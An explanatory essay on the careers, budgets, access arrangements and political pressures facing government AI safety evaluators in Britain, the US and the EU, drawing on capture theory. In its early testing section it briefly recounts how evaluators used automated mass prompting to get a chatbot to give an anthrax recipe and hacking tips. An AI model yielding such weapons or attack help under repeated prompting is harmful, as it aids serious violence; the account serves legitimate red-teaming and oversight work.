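# The incentives of government AI safety evaluators: careers, budgets and political pressure

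## Who the evaluators are and what they depend on

Government AI safety evaluators are public employees who test advanced AI models and tell ministers, officials and sometimes the public what those models can do. Most work in national institutes. Britain launched the first in November 2023 at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea have since set up similar bodies. Evaluators focus on the most capable models, which come from a few companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They also focus on the most serious harms: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and systems that escape their operators' control.

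The British and American institutes evaluate AI models but cannot block their release, whereas a medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market until the manufacturer has shown that it works. Companies decide whether to give the institutes a model at all. The institutes' findings are useful only if evaluators look for bad news and report it, and critics fear that evaluators' circumstances discourage both. Evaluators are paid by a government, need the cooperation of the companies they examine, and work in a labour market where those same companies pay best.

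It is easy to show that an evaluator has a reason to please a company or a minister. It takes more evidence to show that this reason changed what the evaluator did, and still more to show that it changed a published result. People arguing about these institutes often treat evidence for one of these claims as proof of the next.

### From access to publication

When Anthropic announced its model Mythos in April 2026, it did not release the model to the public because it feared that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The UK's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the US to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. Pre-release testing starts with this access, which the company grants voluntarily. In a June 2026 House of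 Lords debate, which appears in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said that early access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, had helped to identify risks in advance.

Evaluators then look at a model's capabilities and the strength of its safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. In spring 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network far faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours. In a safeguard test that The Star describes, four evaluators asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get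 hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

How much a test uncovers depends partly on how much computing power the evaluators can use. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a briefing in which the institute cautioned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

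The AI Security Institute's evaluators first share their findings privately. The company receives the results, tries to fix the fault and reports back. The evaluators also send findings to senior UK officials and other governments, according to the institute's *Misuse Red Team* job advert of September 2026. Keeping the findings private is sensible, because a published method for defeating a safeguard would help attackers until the company had fixed it. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a finding is being withheld for security or to avoid giving offence.

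A public summary may follow. The institute released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic's announcement, and security experts cited them widely, but The Star also reports that the institute keeps much of its research private. AI companies usually publish a "system card" or "model card" with a new model, describing the tests it went through. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from its American counterpart. Because the companies write these cards, some of a public body's findings reach readers in the words of the firm it examined.

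In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute its next model, Mythos 5.1. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Two weeks later it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the UK testers until US officials had examined them. An American official justified the request by saying that these were American companies (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had gone through the institute's tests before its release, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

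Washington dropped the request in October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the first press report of the request on 24 September and the report of its reversal on 11 October. Anthropic had been holding back Mythos 5.1 since at least 9 September. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" of testing the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement would last, because Britain was "reliant on someone else's technology".

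### Names, money and legal powers

The UK institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that "security" better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The institute's website still named the old department in October.

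The US institute started under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

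The EU AI Office, by contrast, is part of the European Commission and enforces the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. Testing is one of its several tasks.

| | UK institute | US institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent department | Cabinet Office (since July 2026) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | European Commission, directorate-general for digital policy |
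| Legal basis | No statute; ministers created it | No statute; the Commerce Secretary re-established it in 2025 | Commission decision of January 2024, and the AI Act |
| Power to compel access | None | None; voluntary agreements | Yes, with fines for refusal |
| Budget | £66m a year (about $88m) | $10m a year from Congress; about $15m in 2026 with a loan | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Headcount | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff | A few dozen (inferred from the UK figure) | About 125 in 2025, in several units, one of them for AI safety |
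| Employment | Employees, loans, secondments, consulting contracts | Federal employees | Permanent officials, temporary and contract staff |

Press accounts of the institutes' budgets differ, mostly because they count different things. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story, puts the US institute's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, which makes the UK budget almost six times as large. The extra $5 million is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. Both ratios are consistent with the £66 million (about $88 million) per financial year on the AI Security Institute's *About* page. The $15 million is the better guide to what the US institute could spend in 2026, but only about $10 million of that looks like funding it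 can count on. The £360 million that The Star mentions looks like a commitment over several years, so it isn't comparable with the annual American figures. The UK institute also has priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

UK ministers have shown little interest in giving the AI Security Institute legal powers. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get any, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave the Lords a similar answer in October. In Washington, bills to write the US institute into law were still pending in the summer of 2026. The European Commission has stronger formal powers. Under the AI Act it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, require access to the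 model in order to evaluate it, and, since August 2026, fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An evaluator with such powers doesn't need a company's consent, but it still depends on the company for information because the developer writes the documents.

Elsewhere, the institutes tend to sit inside research or technology agencies. Japan's belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Canada's institute is under the industry ministry, and the government announced C$50 million for it over five years. South Korea's is part of a state-funded electronics research institute.

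The American institute's work is shaped by its place within NIST, which writes voluntary measurement methods and guidance for companies rather than policing them. NIST involves those companies in the writing, and in 2024 it brought more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations into a consortium on AI safety. It also puts drafts out for public comment, and one on measuring how far AI helps people carry out harmful tasks is open until February 2027, according to NIST. Under the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute is to serve as "industry’s primary point of contact" in government, assist with voluntary standards, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Transformer reports that some members of Congress would like to move the institute to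 another department because the Commerce Department exists to promote growth, which can conflict with safety. Cooperating with industry is a sensible way to write standards that engineers will use, but it may be less suited to telling the public that a consortium member has built something dangerous.

### The staff

Evaluators are scarce, and AI companies want to hire them too. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the UK institute approached the Commission in 2024 because it wanted to hire some of the most heavily recruited specialists in their fields. Most of the institute's offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, and at the top level £70,395 of the £145,000 is a "technical allowance" on top of an ordinary civil-service salary. This pay is high for the civil service but low for the industry. The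 Star reports that many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages, and some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty".

An AI Safety Institute advert from 2024 offered temporary posts, loans and secondments of 12 to 24 months. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page of November 2026 lists secondments and consulting contracts as well as full-time employment. Its advert of April 2026, *Research Scientist, AISI*, invited civil servants to join on loan from their own departments. Civil servants on loan have a government job to return to, but a machine-learning researcher on a fixed term has to find another job, quite possibly at a company whose models he or she has been testing.

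Many evaluators have already worked at AI companies. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer until September 2026, previously led OpenAI's governance team. The institute's research leaders have included people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, the American institute's head of AI safety, previously led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after taking the post. Staff also come from the intelligence services. Adam Beaumont, the UK institute's interim director until August 2026, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and went back to it, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported. His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a technology entrepreneur and a long-standing government adviser.

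### Four pressures and three decisions

The first pressure on these staff comes from their careers. The "revolving door" is the movement of people between a public body and the industry it examines, and most evaluators with technical skills have made such a move or could. The prospect of a company job might make an evaluator lenient, to win goodwill, or strict, to prove their ability. These moves show that the prospect is real, but not which effect it has. Politicians still worry about them. In September 2026 a UK Parliament committee voiced concern that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role, though he was not an evaluator.

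The budget affects the institute as a whole before it affects individual staff. It limits how many models the evaluators can examine at once and how intensively they can test each one. It also gives managers a reason to prefer work that the people who approve the funds will value.

Access dependence means that a body needs a company's consent or information to test its product. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs reported as early as 2024 that the UK institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. In theory, evaluators have a reason to be lenient because a company they embarrass might not let them test its next model. The record so far only partly supports that theory. According to The Star, UK evaluators have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, and the companies kept returning for testing. There is also no sign that Anthropic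 held back Mythos 5.1 in response to an unwelcome finding; the known pressure on it came from the White House.

Political exposure is how much power elected or appointed officials have to dismiss staff, cut budgets or stop publication. It is high in the United States, where the White House removed the institute's new director four days into the job in April 2026. The British institute advertises its "direct lines to No. 10" to recruits. Those lines give evaluators influence but also leave them more exposed to ministers' displeasure.

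Career, budget or access pressure can lead to regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Economists usually trace the idea to George Stigler's 1971 work. Political exposure can distort an institute's work without capture, because the beneficiary may be a minister rather than a company.

Pressure can affect an evaluator's work at three points: the choice of what to test, the search itself, and the report. What evaluators test already differs between countries. The US mandate directs them to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and to the models of foreign adversaries. The UK institute also studies biological, chemical and cyber risks, along with whether models behave as intended, whether people can keep control of them, and how they sway human opinions. Computing power, access and persistence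 limit the search. An evaluator who stops after an hour, for example, will not find a flaw that takes six hours to find. When evaluators report a finding, someone decides whether it goes only to the company, to officials or to the public.

An evaluator can therefore give in to pressure without falsifying anything. If it left a test off the list, ended it early or sent the result only to the company, the published record would be the same as for a model with no flaw. To detect the influence of an incentive, one has to know which tests the institute considered and what it found in private. The institute, the company and the ministers whose conduct is in question hold much of that information.

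## The view that evaluators are drawn towards the companies they test

The theory behind this view comes from economics and predates government testing of AI. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries seek regulation because the state can give them things the market cannot, such as subsidies, fixed prices and barriers against new competitors. They offer politicians votes and money in return. The public bears the cost, but each person loses so little that hardly anyone bothers to learn about a rule and oppose it. Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from road competition.

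AI evaluators don't set prices or hand out licences, so Stigler's account fits them only loosely. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991), describes a situation much closer to theirs. Its model has a legislature, an agency and a firm. The firm knows its true costs and the legislature doesn't, so the legislature pays the firm more than it needs to. The agency sometimes finds proof of the true costs. It cannot forge proof, but it can either report what it finds or, if it has been captured, pretend that it found nothing.

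A firm that would lose an amount L if the agency disclosed its secret would spend up to L to prevent this. It can't hand over cash, so it has to pay indirectly, for example with a later job. A favour worth £1 to the official costs the firm £(1 + λ), where λ measures the waste in paying this way. The most an official can get for staying quiet is therefore L ÷ (1 + λ). If the legislature pays at least that much for each disclosure, the official gains nothing by hiding the secret. A government that worries about capture can raise the reward, make favours harder to deliver, or regulate in a way that leaves the firm less to gain from its secret. Laffont and Tirole emphasise the last option most.

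The model suits AI testing well in one respect. Anyone with the same access can rerun a prompt that defeats a safeguard, so an evaluator would struggle to invent a flaw but could easily fail to mention one. Evaluators also gain little from reporting an extra finding beyond professional pride and the respect of their colleagues, because they are paid by grade. On the other hand, L may be smaller for an AI company than for a drug manufacturer, because the institutes can't block a release and a company that hears of a flaw privately can often fix it before anyone else finds out. That would give the company less reason to pay for an evaluator's silence.

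Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry might capture it, for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which issues policymakers discuss, and 13 named advocacy. Nine mentioned companies' control over the information policymakers receive, and seven mentioned companies' status. The experts worried mainly about weak regulation or none. Their answers are informed opinions about policy in general, so they offer little direct evidence about testing, but agenda-setting and control of information could both affect an evaluator's work.

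### The pay gap

Laffont and Tirole listed future employment among the ways a firm can reward an official. Job adverts give a rough idea of how large that reward could be for an evaluator at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute's pay levels come from an advert for one of its technical posts, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*. The company pay levels come from two Anthropic adverts for London posts, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) and *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling* (2026).

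| Post | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|
| UK institute, level 3 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| UK institute, level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| UK institute, level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| UK institute, level 6 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| UK institute, level 7 | £145,000 |
| Anthropic, safety research | £250,000–£270,000 |
| Anthropic, developing new models | £260,000–£630,000 |

The lowest salary in Anthropic's safety advert is 72% above the institute's top rate and more than twice the pay at level 5. The highest salary for developing new models is over four times the institute's top rate. The institute contributes 28.97% of base salary to staff pensions, which narrows the gap a little. At the top level, base salary is only about half of total pay, so the contribution is roughly £20,000 a year. AI companies usually give staff shares on top of salary.

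An evaluator could earn this extra money without changing city or, in many cases, subject. Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make models behave as intended, is advertising jobs in London on "AI control", meaning methods that keep advanced systems safe in unfamiliar conditions. Evaluators at the institute also study whether people can keep control of AI systems.

Still, the institute's staff knew about the pay gap when they took the job. AISI's recruitment page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, advertises research "without product pressure" and a part in governing the technology. People who find that attractive probably care less about money than the average researcher, so the salaries alone overstate the temptation. But an evaluator who happily accepts £110,000 at 27 may want higher pay after having two children and taking on a London mortgage.

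### What a harsh finding does to a career

Whether the pay gap makes an evaluator lenient depends on how a harsh finding changes the chance of being hired. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show why.

An evaluator earns £110,000 a year and could earn £260,000 at an AI company. She would expect to stay there for three years, so the job would pay her £450,000 more in total. She has found a serious flaw in the company's new model and must decide whether to include it in her report. If she writes a mild report, she has a 20% chance of getting the job.

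- If the company resents the finding, her chance falls to 15%. Five percentage points of £450,000 is £22,500, so honesty costs her £22,500.
- If the company admires the work, her chance rises to 25%, and honesty earns her £22,500.
- If the company doesn't care, the pay gap gives her no reason to write either report.

The favour hypothesis holds that officials go easy on firms that may later hire them, which requires that strictness usually hurts an evaluator's chances of being hired. The skill hypothesis holds that officials work harder and more strictly because firms pay for proven expertise, which requires that strictness usually helps. Doubling the pay gap between government and industry would double the expected loss from strictness under the first hypothesis and the expected gain under the second. A large gap therefore shows that an evaluator's career incentive is strong, but not whether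 it favours leniency or strictness.

The calculation changes when several companies might hire the evaluator. Suppose a critical finding lowers her chance of a job at the company she tested by five percentage points but raises it by three points at each of two competitors. The net change is one point in her favour, worth £4,500. In a market like this, leniency benefits her only if the companies share a dislike of strict evaluators or she strongly prefers the one she tested.

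She also has to consider that someone else might find the flaw if she leaves it out. If there is a 10% chance of that, and the embarrassment would cost her £150,000 in later earnings, staying quiet has an expected cost of £15,000. That is less than the £22,500 she would lose by reporting the flaw, so she is better off staying quiet. At a 20% chance the expected cost is £30,000, and she is better off reporting it. Thousands of users try to trick a public chatbot, and one of them may well find a weak safeguard, but far fewer people can check whether a model gives sound advice on a biological weapon. The temptation to stay quiet would therefore be strongest where an institute's work is hardest for others to do.

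An evaluator's incentives also depend on which team is hiring. A company's safety team wants people who can break models, and a severe report demonstrates that skill. A policy or government-affairs team wants people who know officials and get on with them, and a reputation for embarrassing the company may count against a candidate. This reasoning makes the favour hypothesis more plausible for directors and advisers than for the people who run the tests.

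### Who has moved, and in which direction

The best-documented moves between AI companies and government involve prominent people, and few of them were evaluators in any ordinary sense.

| Person | Role in government | Part in testing | Company | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, US institute | Technical leader | OpenAI | Into government |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, UK institute | Technical leader | OpenAI | Into government |
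| Elizabeth Kelly | First director, US institute | Ran the institute | Anthropic | Out of government |
| Matt Clifford | Prime minister's AI adviser; chair of a research agency | None | Anthropic | Out of government |
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister | None | Anthropic, Microsoft | Out of government |
| Dean Ball | US administration adviser on AI | None | OpenAI | Out of government |

The two technical leaders moved into government. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a non-profit research group before he joined the American institute in 2024. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the UK institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She had been the institute's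 most senior technical leader and presumably had her pick of company jobs, but she did not take one.

Elizabeth Kelly's case comes closer to what critics fear. She ran the American body, then called the AI Safety Institute, when it signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. She left in early 2025 and soon afterwards joined Anthropic to lead its work on beneficial uses of AI in fields such as health and education. She was a lawyer and policy adviser who managed the institute rather than testing models herself, and no public evidence suggests that the prospect of a job affected its findings. But a director's next employer matters because a director can influence which models staff test and what they publish.

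The other people who left were politicians and advisers. Sunak announced the UK institute as prime minister in 2023. He later applied to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vetted former ministers' jobs at the time, for permission to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic (ACOBA, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, 2025). Ball went from advising the Trump administration on AI policy to a similar job at OpenAI.

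This list surely misses people, because newspapers don't report on junior researchers who leave an institute for a company, and neither institute appears to publish figures on where its staff go when they leave. If testers often go on to work for companies whose models they examined, the public record would not show it.

### The Clifford case

Matt Clifford's move attracted far more attention than any other. Clifford had helped create the taskforce that became the UK institute, and wrote the government's plan for AI. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science and doesn't test AI models. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, to lead its dealings with governments outside North America. He would join a policy team of 70, according to The Stack's *UK's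 ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, and planned to go on chairing ARIA.

Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) she called the plan a "clear conflict of interest". She asked what would stop ARIA's commercially valuable information from reaching the company, and whether the government ever considered a conflict too serious for recusal to solve. Clifford resigned on 6 September, saying he didn't want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from MPs had forced him out, but Clifford said nobody had asked him to go. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, then asked ministers to publish the conflict assessment and say whether they would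 review the rules on moves to technology companies.

Both organisations defended the original arrangement. An ARIA spokesperson said that the sponsoring department had reviewed it and agreed "robust mitigations", including that Clifford would step back from any business where a conflict could arise. Anthropic said that he had no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and could not see them. ARIA holds a commercial licence for Anthropic's technology, so the agency's chair was going to work for one of its suppliers. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, which reported both replies, also noted that nobody had alleged improper conduct by Clifford and that there was no evidence of it.

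The science minister, Chris McDonald, gave the government's account in a letter to Onwurah on 18 September (McDonald 2026). He wrote that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and in August had agreed safeguards with the department's interim permanent secretary, its top civil servant. Clifford would stay as chair until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. During that time ARIA could not enter any partnership with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the safeguards. McDonald did not include the original assessment in his letter, but he said he had asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts of interest.

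The campaigner Tom Darling made the critics' broader argument in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*. Darling described such hires as a "soft" corruption of public life. He said Clifford would take with him contacts among senior politicians and officials, as well as knowledge of British start-ups that Anthropic might compete with or buy. He wanted a legal waiting period before policymakers could join companies they had made policy about. These are serious objections, but they concern what someone does after leaving a public post, while the favour hypothesis concerns what someone does before leaving. Even if Darling is right about Clifford, the case does not show whether any evaluator has softened a test.

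### Friends, assumptions and shares

An evaluator who never wants a company job might still be drawn towards the companies. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak argued that regulators are more likely to accept a view from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people they know socially. Regulators can sincerely hold such a view without anyone having offered them anything.

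All three conditions are likely to hold in AI safety. The field is small, and its researchers studied in the same departments, attend the same conferences and change employers often. An evaluator's former flatmate may have built the safeguard she is testing. Friendship could make her slower to call a flaw serious or readier to accept the company's explanation of it. A friend inside the company could also help her by telling her where to look for flaws.

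Shared assumptions are harder to detect because nobody in the group notices them. Company safety teams and government evaluators worry about much the same things, chiefly biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Critics could argue that the companies set this agenda, since they popularised several of these concerns and people trained there now work in government. But a security service with no ties to the industry would probably worry about weapons and cyberattacks too. The overlap alone doesn't show whether evaluators adopted the companies' priorities or both groups judged the risks correctly.

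Evaluators may also be drawn towards a company because their colleagues own shares in it. People who leave an AI company often keep shares, and a team that recruits from the industry may include some of them. American law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances or those of a spouse or young child, but it doesn't cover a colleague's finances. Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, gave up his Anthropic stake, but neither institute appears to publish what its evaluators own. Colleagues' shareholdings are probably the weakest of these sources of pressure. A safeguard flaw that the company repairs within days would hardly change the value of a very large firm, so the pressure would come mostly from awkwardness between colleagues.

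The institute's recruiters also advertise early access to unreleased models and work with leading AI companies as benefits of the job. If a company stopped cooperating, the work would be less interesting as well as less useful. Evaluators therefore have a personal reason to stay on good terms with the companies, even if they never intend to leave the institute.

### The missing evidence

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for claims of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Someone making such a claim should say what the public interest required, show that the decision moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted to cause this intentionally. The case against the evaluators does not yet meet any part of that standard. Critics have documented a large pay gap, well-known people moving between evaluators and companies in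 both directions, and one badly handled conflict of interest at an agency that tests no models. They have not identified a finding that an evaluator dropped, delayed or toned down to please a company.

Some evidence also counts against the simple version of the theory. The UK institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, which would be unlikely if it were going easy on companies its staff might later work for. Evaluators could still be lenient by reporting the flaws they find but choosing not to run the tests most likely to embarrass a company. The published record would not show this. An evaluator could describe such a decision, but none has done so publicly.

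## The view that movement to and from industry makes evaluators better

Some economists think the prospect of a company job can make an official stricter and more capable. Yeon-Koo Che made the main argument in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (1995). He studied how a regulator's effort changes when she may later work in the industry she monitors.

An evaluator who knows which skills the industry pays for will work to acquire them, and they also make her better at her present job. If she learns to break safeguards because AI companies value that ability, she will break more of them for the government too. Companies cannot easily see how skilled she is, so she has to show them. Che argued that she may do this by regulating more aggressively, since a less skilled regulator would struggle to produce a difficult finding.

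Che also considered collusion, a side deal in which the regulator hides her findings in return for a reward from the firm. She can make such a deal only if she has found something, so the hope of one makes her look harder. Some deals fail, and the government then receives findings that she would not otherwise have made.

### The worked example with a reward for rigour

The evaluator in the earlier example earns £110,000 and could earn £450,000 more over three years at an AI company. The numbers are again invented. This time companies admire rigour, so finding a serious flaw raises her chance of a job by five percentage points, which is worth an expected £22,500. The standard tests have a 30% chance of uncovering the flaw. If she gives up several weekends to build a better attack, the chance rises to 60%.

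The government pays her the same salary whether or not she does the extra work. But the work adds 30% of £22,500, or £6,750, to her expected later earnings, which may be enough to make her do it. The table shows what the government gains if she does the extra work and then hides some of what she finds.

| Situation | Chance she finds the flaw | Share of findings she hides | Chance the government hears of it |
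|---|---|---|---|
| No career reward | 30% | None | 30% |
| Career reward, no collusion | 60% | None | 60% |
| Career reward, some collusion | 60% | A quarter | 45% |
| Career reward, heavy collusion | 60% | Three-fifths | 24% |

In this example, the government is better off with the career reward as long as the evaluator hides less than half of her findings. A rule closing off company jobs would stop all collusion, but it would take the government from 45% back to 30%.

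This calculation's weakness is that it counts every finding equally. A company would pay most to hide its worst flaws, so the missing quarter might include the most important one. In AI testing, the company can still fix a flaw that the evaluator hides from everyone else, which offers some protection, but the public would not know whether it had done so.

### Why a shared future can help

David Salant's *Behind the Revolving Door* (1995) is about utility regulation and deals more with trust than with skill. A power company cannot get back the money it spends building a plant, so it fears that the regulator will cut prices once the plant is finished. If the two sides expect to deal with each other for years, each has a reason to behave well because the other can punish bad behaviour.

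That reason disappears if both sides leave on the same known date. In the final year neither has anything to lose, so the company expects the regulator to cut prices and doesn't invest. Since cooperation will end that year anyway, there is no reason to protect it the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Salant found that incentives to invest are minimal in this case. They can improve when managers and regulators leave at different times, or when regulators can go on to work for the firms, because someone then still has something to lose by not cooperating.

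An AI company takes a similar risk when it hands over an unreleased model, since evaluators could leak its secrets or publish an attack before the company has a fix. An evaluator who hopes to stay in the field has a strong reason to be careful. That may make companies more willing to grant access, which matters to institutes that can't demand it. But Salant's result is about investment by utilities and doesn't imply that regulators find more faults. An evaluator who guards a company's secrets for the sake of her career might also keep quiet about its failures.

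### Who else could test the models

The practical argument for the revolving door is that few people can do the work. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document of what is now the AI Security Institute, argued that governments needed their own technical expertise to act responsibly on AI. Much of the relevant knowledge is held by the companies, which do not tell the institute's researchers how they train their best models, The Star reports. A researcher who has trained models at a company has a better idea of where safeguards tend to fail and when a company's explanation sounds wrong. Without such people, the institute would have to trust more of what companies tell it.

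This doesn't mean that every evaluator needs a company background. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old who leads the institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. The institute says its technical staff come from industry, universities and non-profits but doesn't appear to publish the proportions, so the claim that most have worked at AI companies is hard to check.

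Stopping evaluators from leaving for companies would also make it harder to recruit them. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) points out that regulators may accept a lower salary because they expect a well-paid job later. In the worked example, a 20% chance of an extra £450,000 is worth £90,000. If a ban removed that chance, the institute would have to pay the researcher £45,000 more in each year of a two-year post to make up for it. For a researcher with an 80% chance, the figure would be £180,000 a year. A ban would therefore put off the people companies want most, who are probably also the ones the institute wants most. De Chiara and Schwarz propose making the restriction conditional, so that skilled officials don't necessarily lose good careers.

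Some evidence suggests that officials care about such restrictions. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (ProMarket, 2023) reports that American officials have kept their pay below the level that triggers one. *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in American states with revolving-door laws had less expertise and served shorter terms than those in other states. The laws may not have caused the whole difference, since states that pass them may differ in other ways.

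In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, the new director of the US institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It did so after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post story cited by MeriTalk. The removal resembled an informal ban on people with such a background. His successor, Chris Fall, came from the research non-profit MITRE and had earlier run the Energy Department's Office of Science.

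### How the UK institute recruits

The UK institute could not have competed for these people through ordinary civil-service hiring. The law normally requires fair and open competition for each post, while AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying. In 2024 the Civil Service Commission, which regulates government recruitment, agreed to a pilot of "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of specialists without the usual competition if the jobs fit agreed limits and candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the hires and later raised the number it allowed. It publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts, and has since extended the method to other organisations. Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, said the approvals had enabled the institute "to compete successfully for highly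 technical, globally sought-after talent".

The institute also needed an exception on pay, and its technical posts are outside the normal pay framework for government digital staff, according to an advert on Tech Nation. A level 3 researcher gets a base salary of £35,720 plus an allowance of £29,280 to £39,280, for a total of £65,000 to £75,000. Across the levels in the advert, the allowance makes up between 45% and 55% of total pay. Senior leaders can earn more than £145,000, which is the maximum for other staff.

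Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, told GovInsider in *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff and that security vetting can keep foreign experts out of classified discussions. The highest level of clearance usually requires at least ten years of UK residence. Wallich also said that name-blind recruitment, meant to be fair, can make it harder to identify people with rare technical skills.

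The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a government unit that builds AI tools for the civil service, had more trouble hiring. It had 46 staff in June 2025 instead of the promised 70, and spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in the previous financial year. Its department blamed recruitment delays (Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025)). The AI Security Institute, which belonged to the same department, grew to about 200 staff, according to its advert for a director. The hiring exceptions probably helped, but so did a larger budget and work that researchers could not easily find elsewhere.

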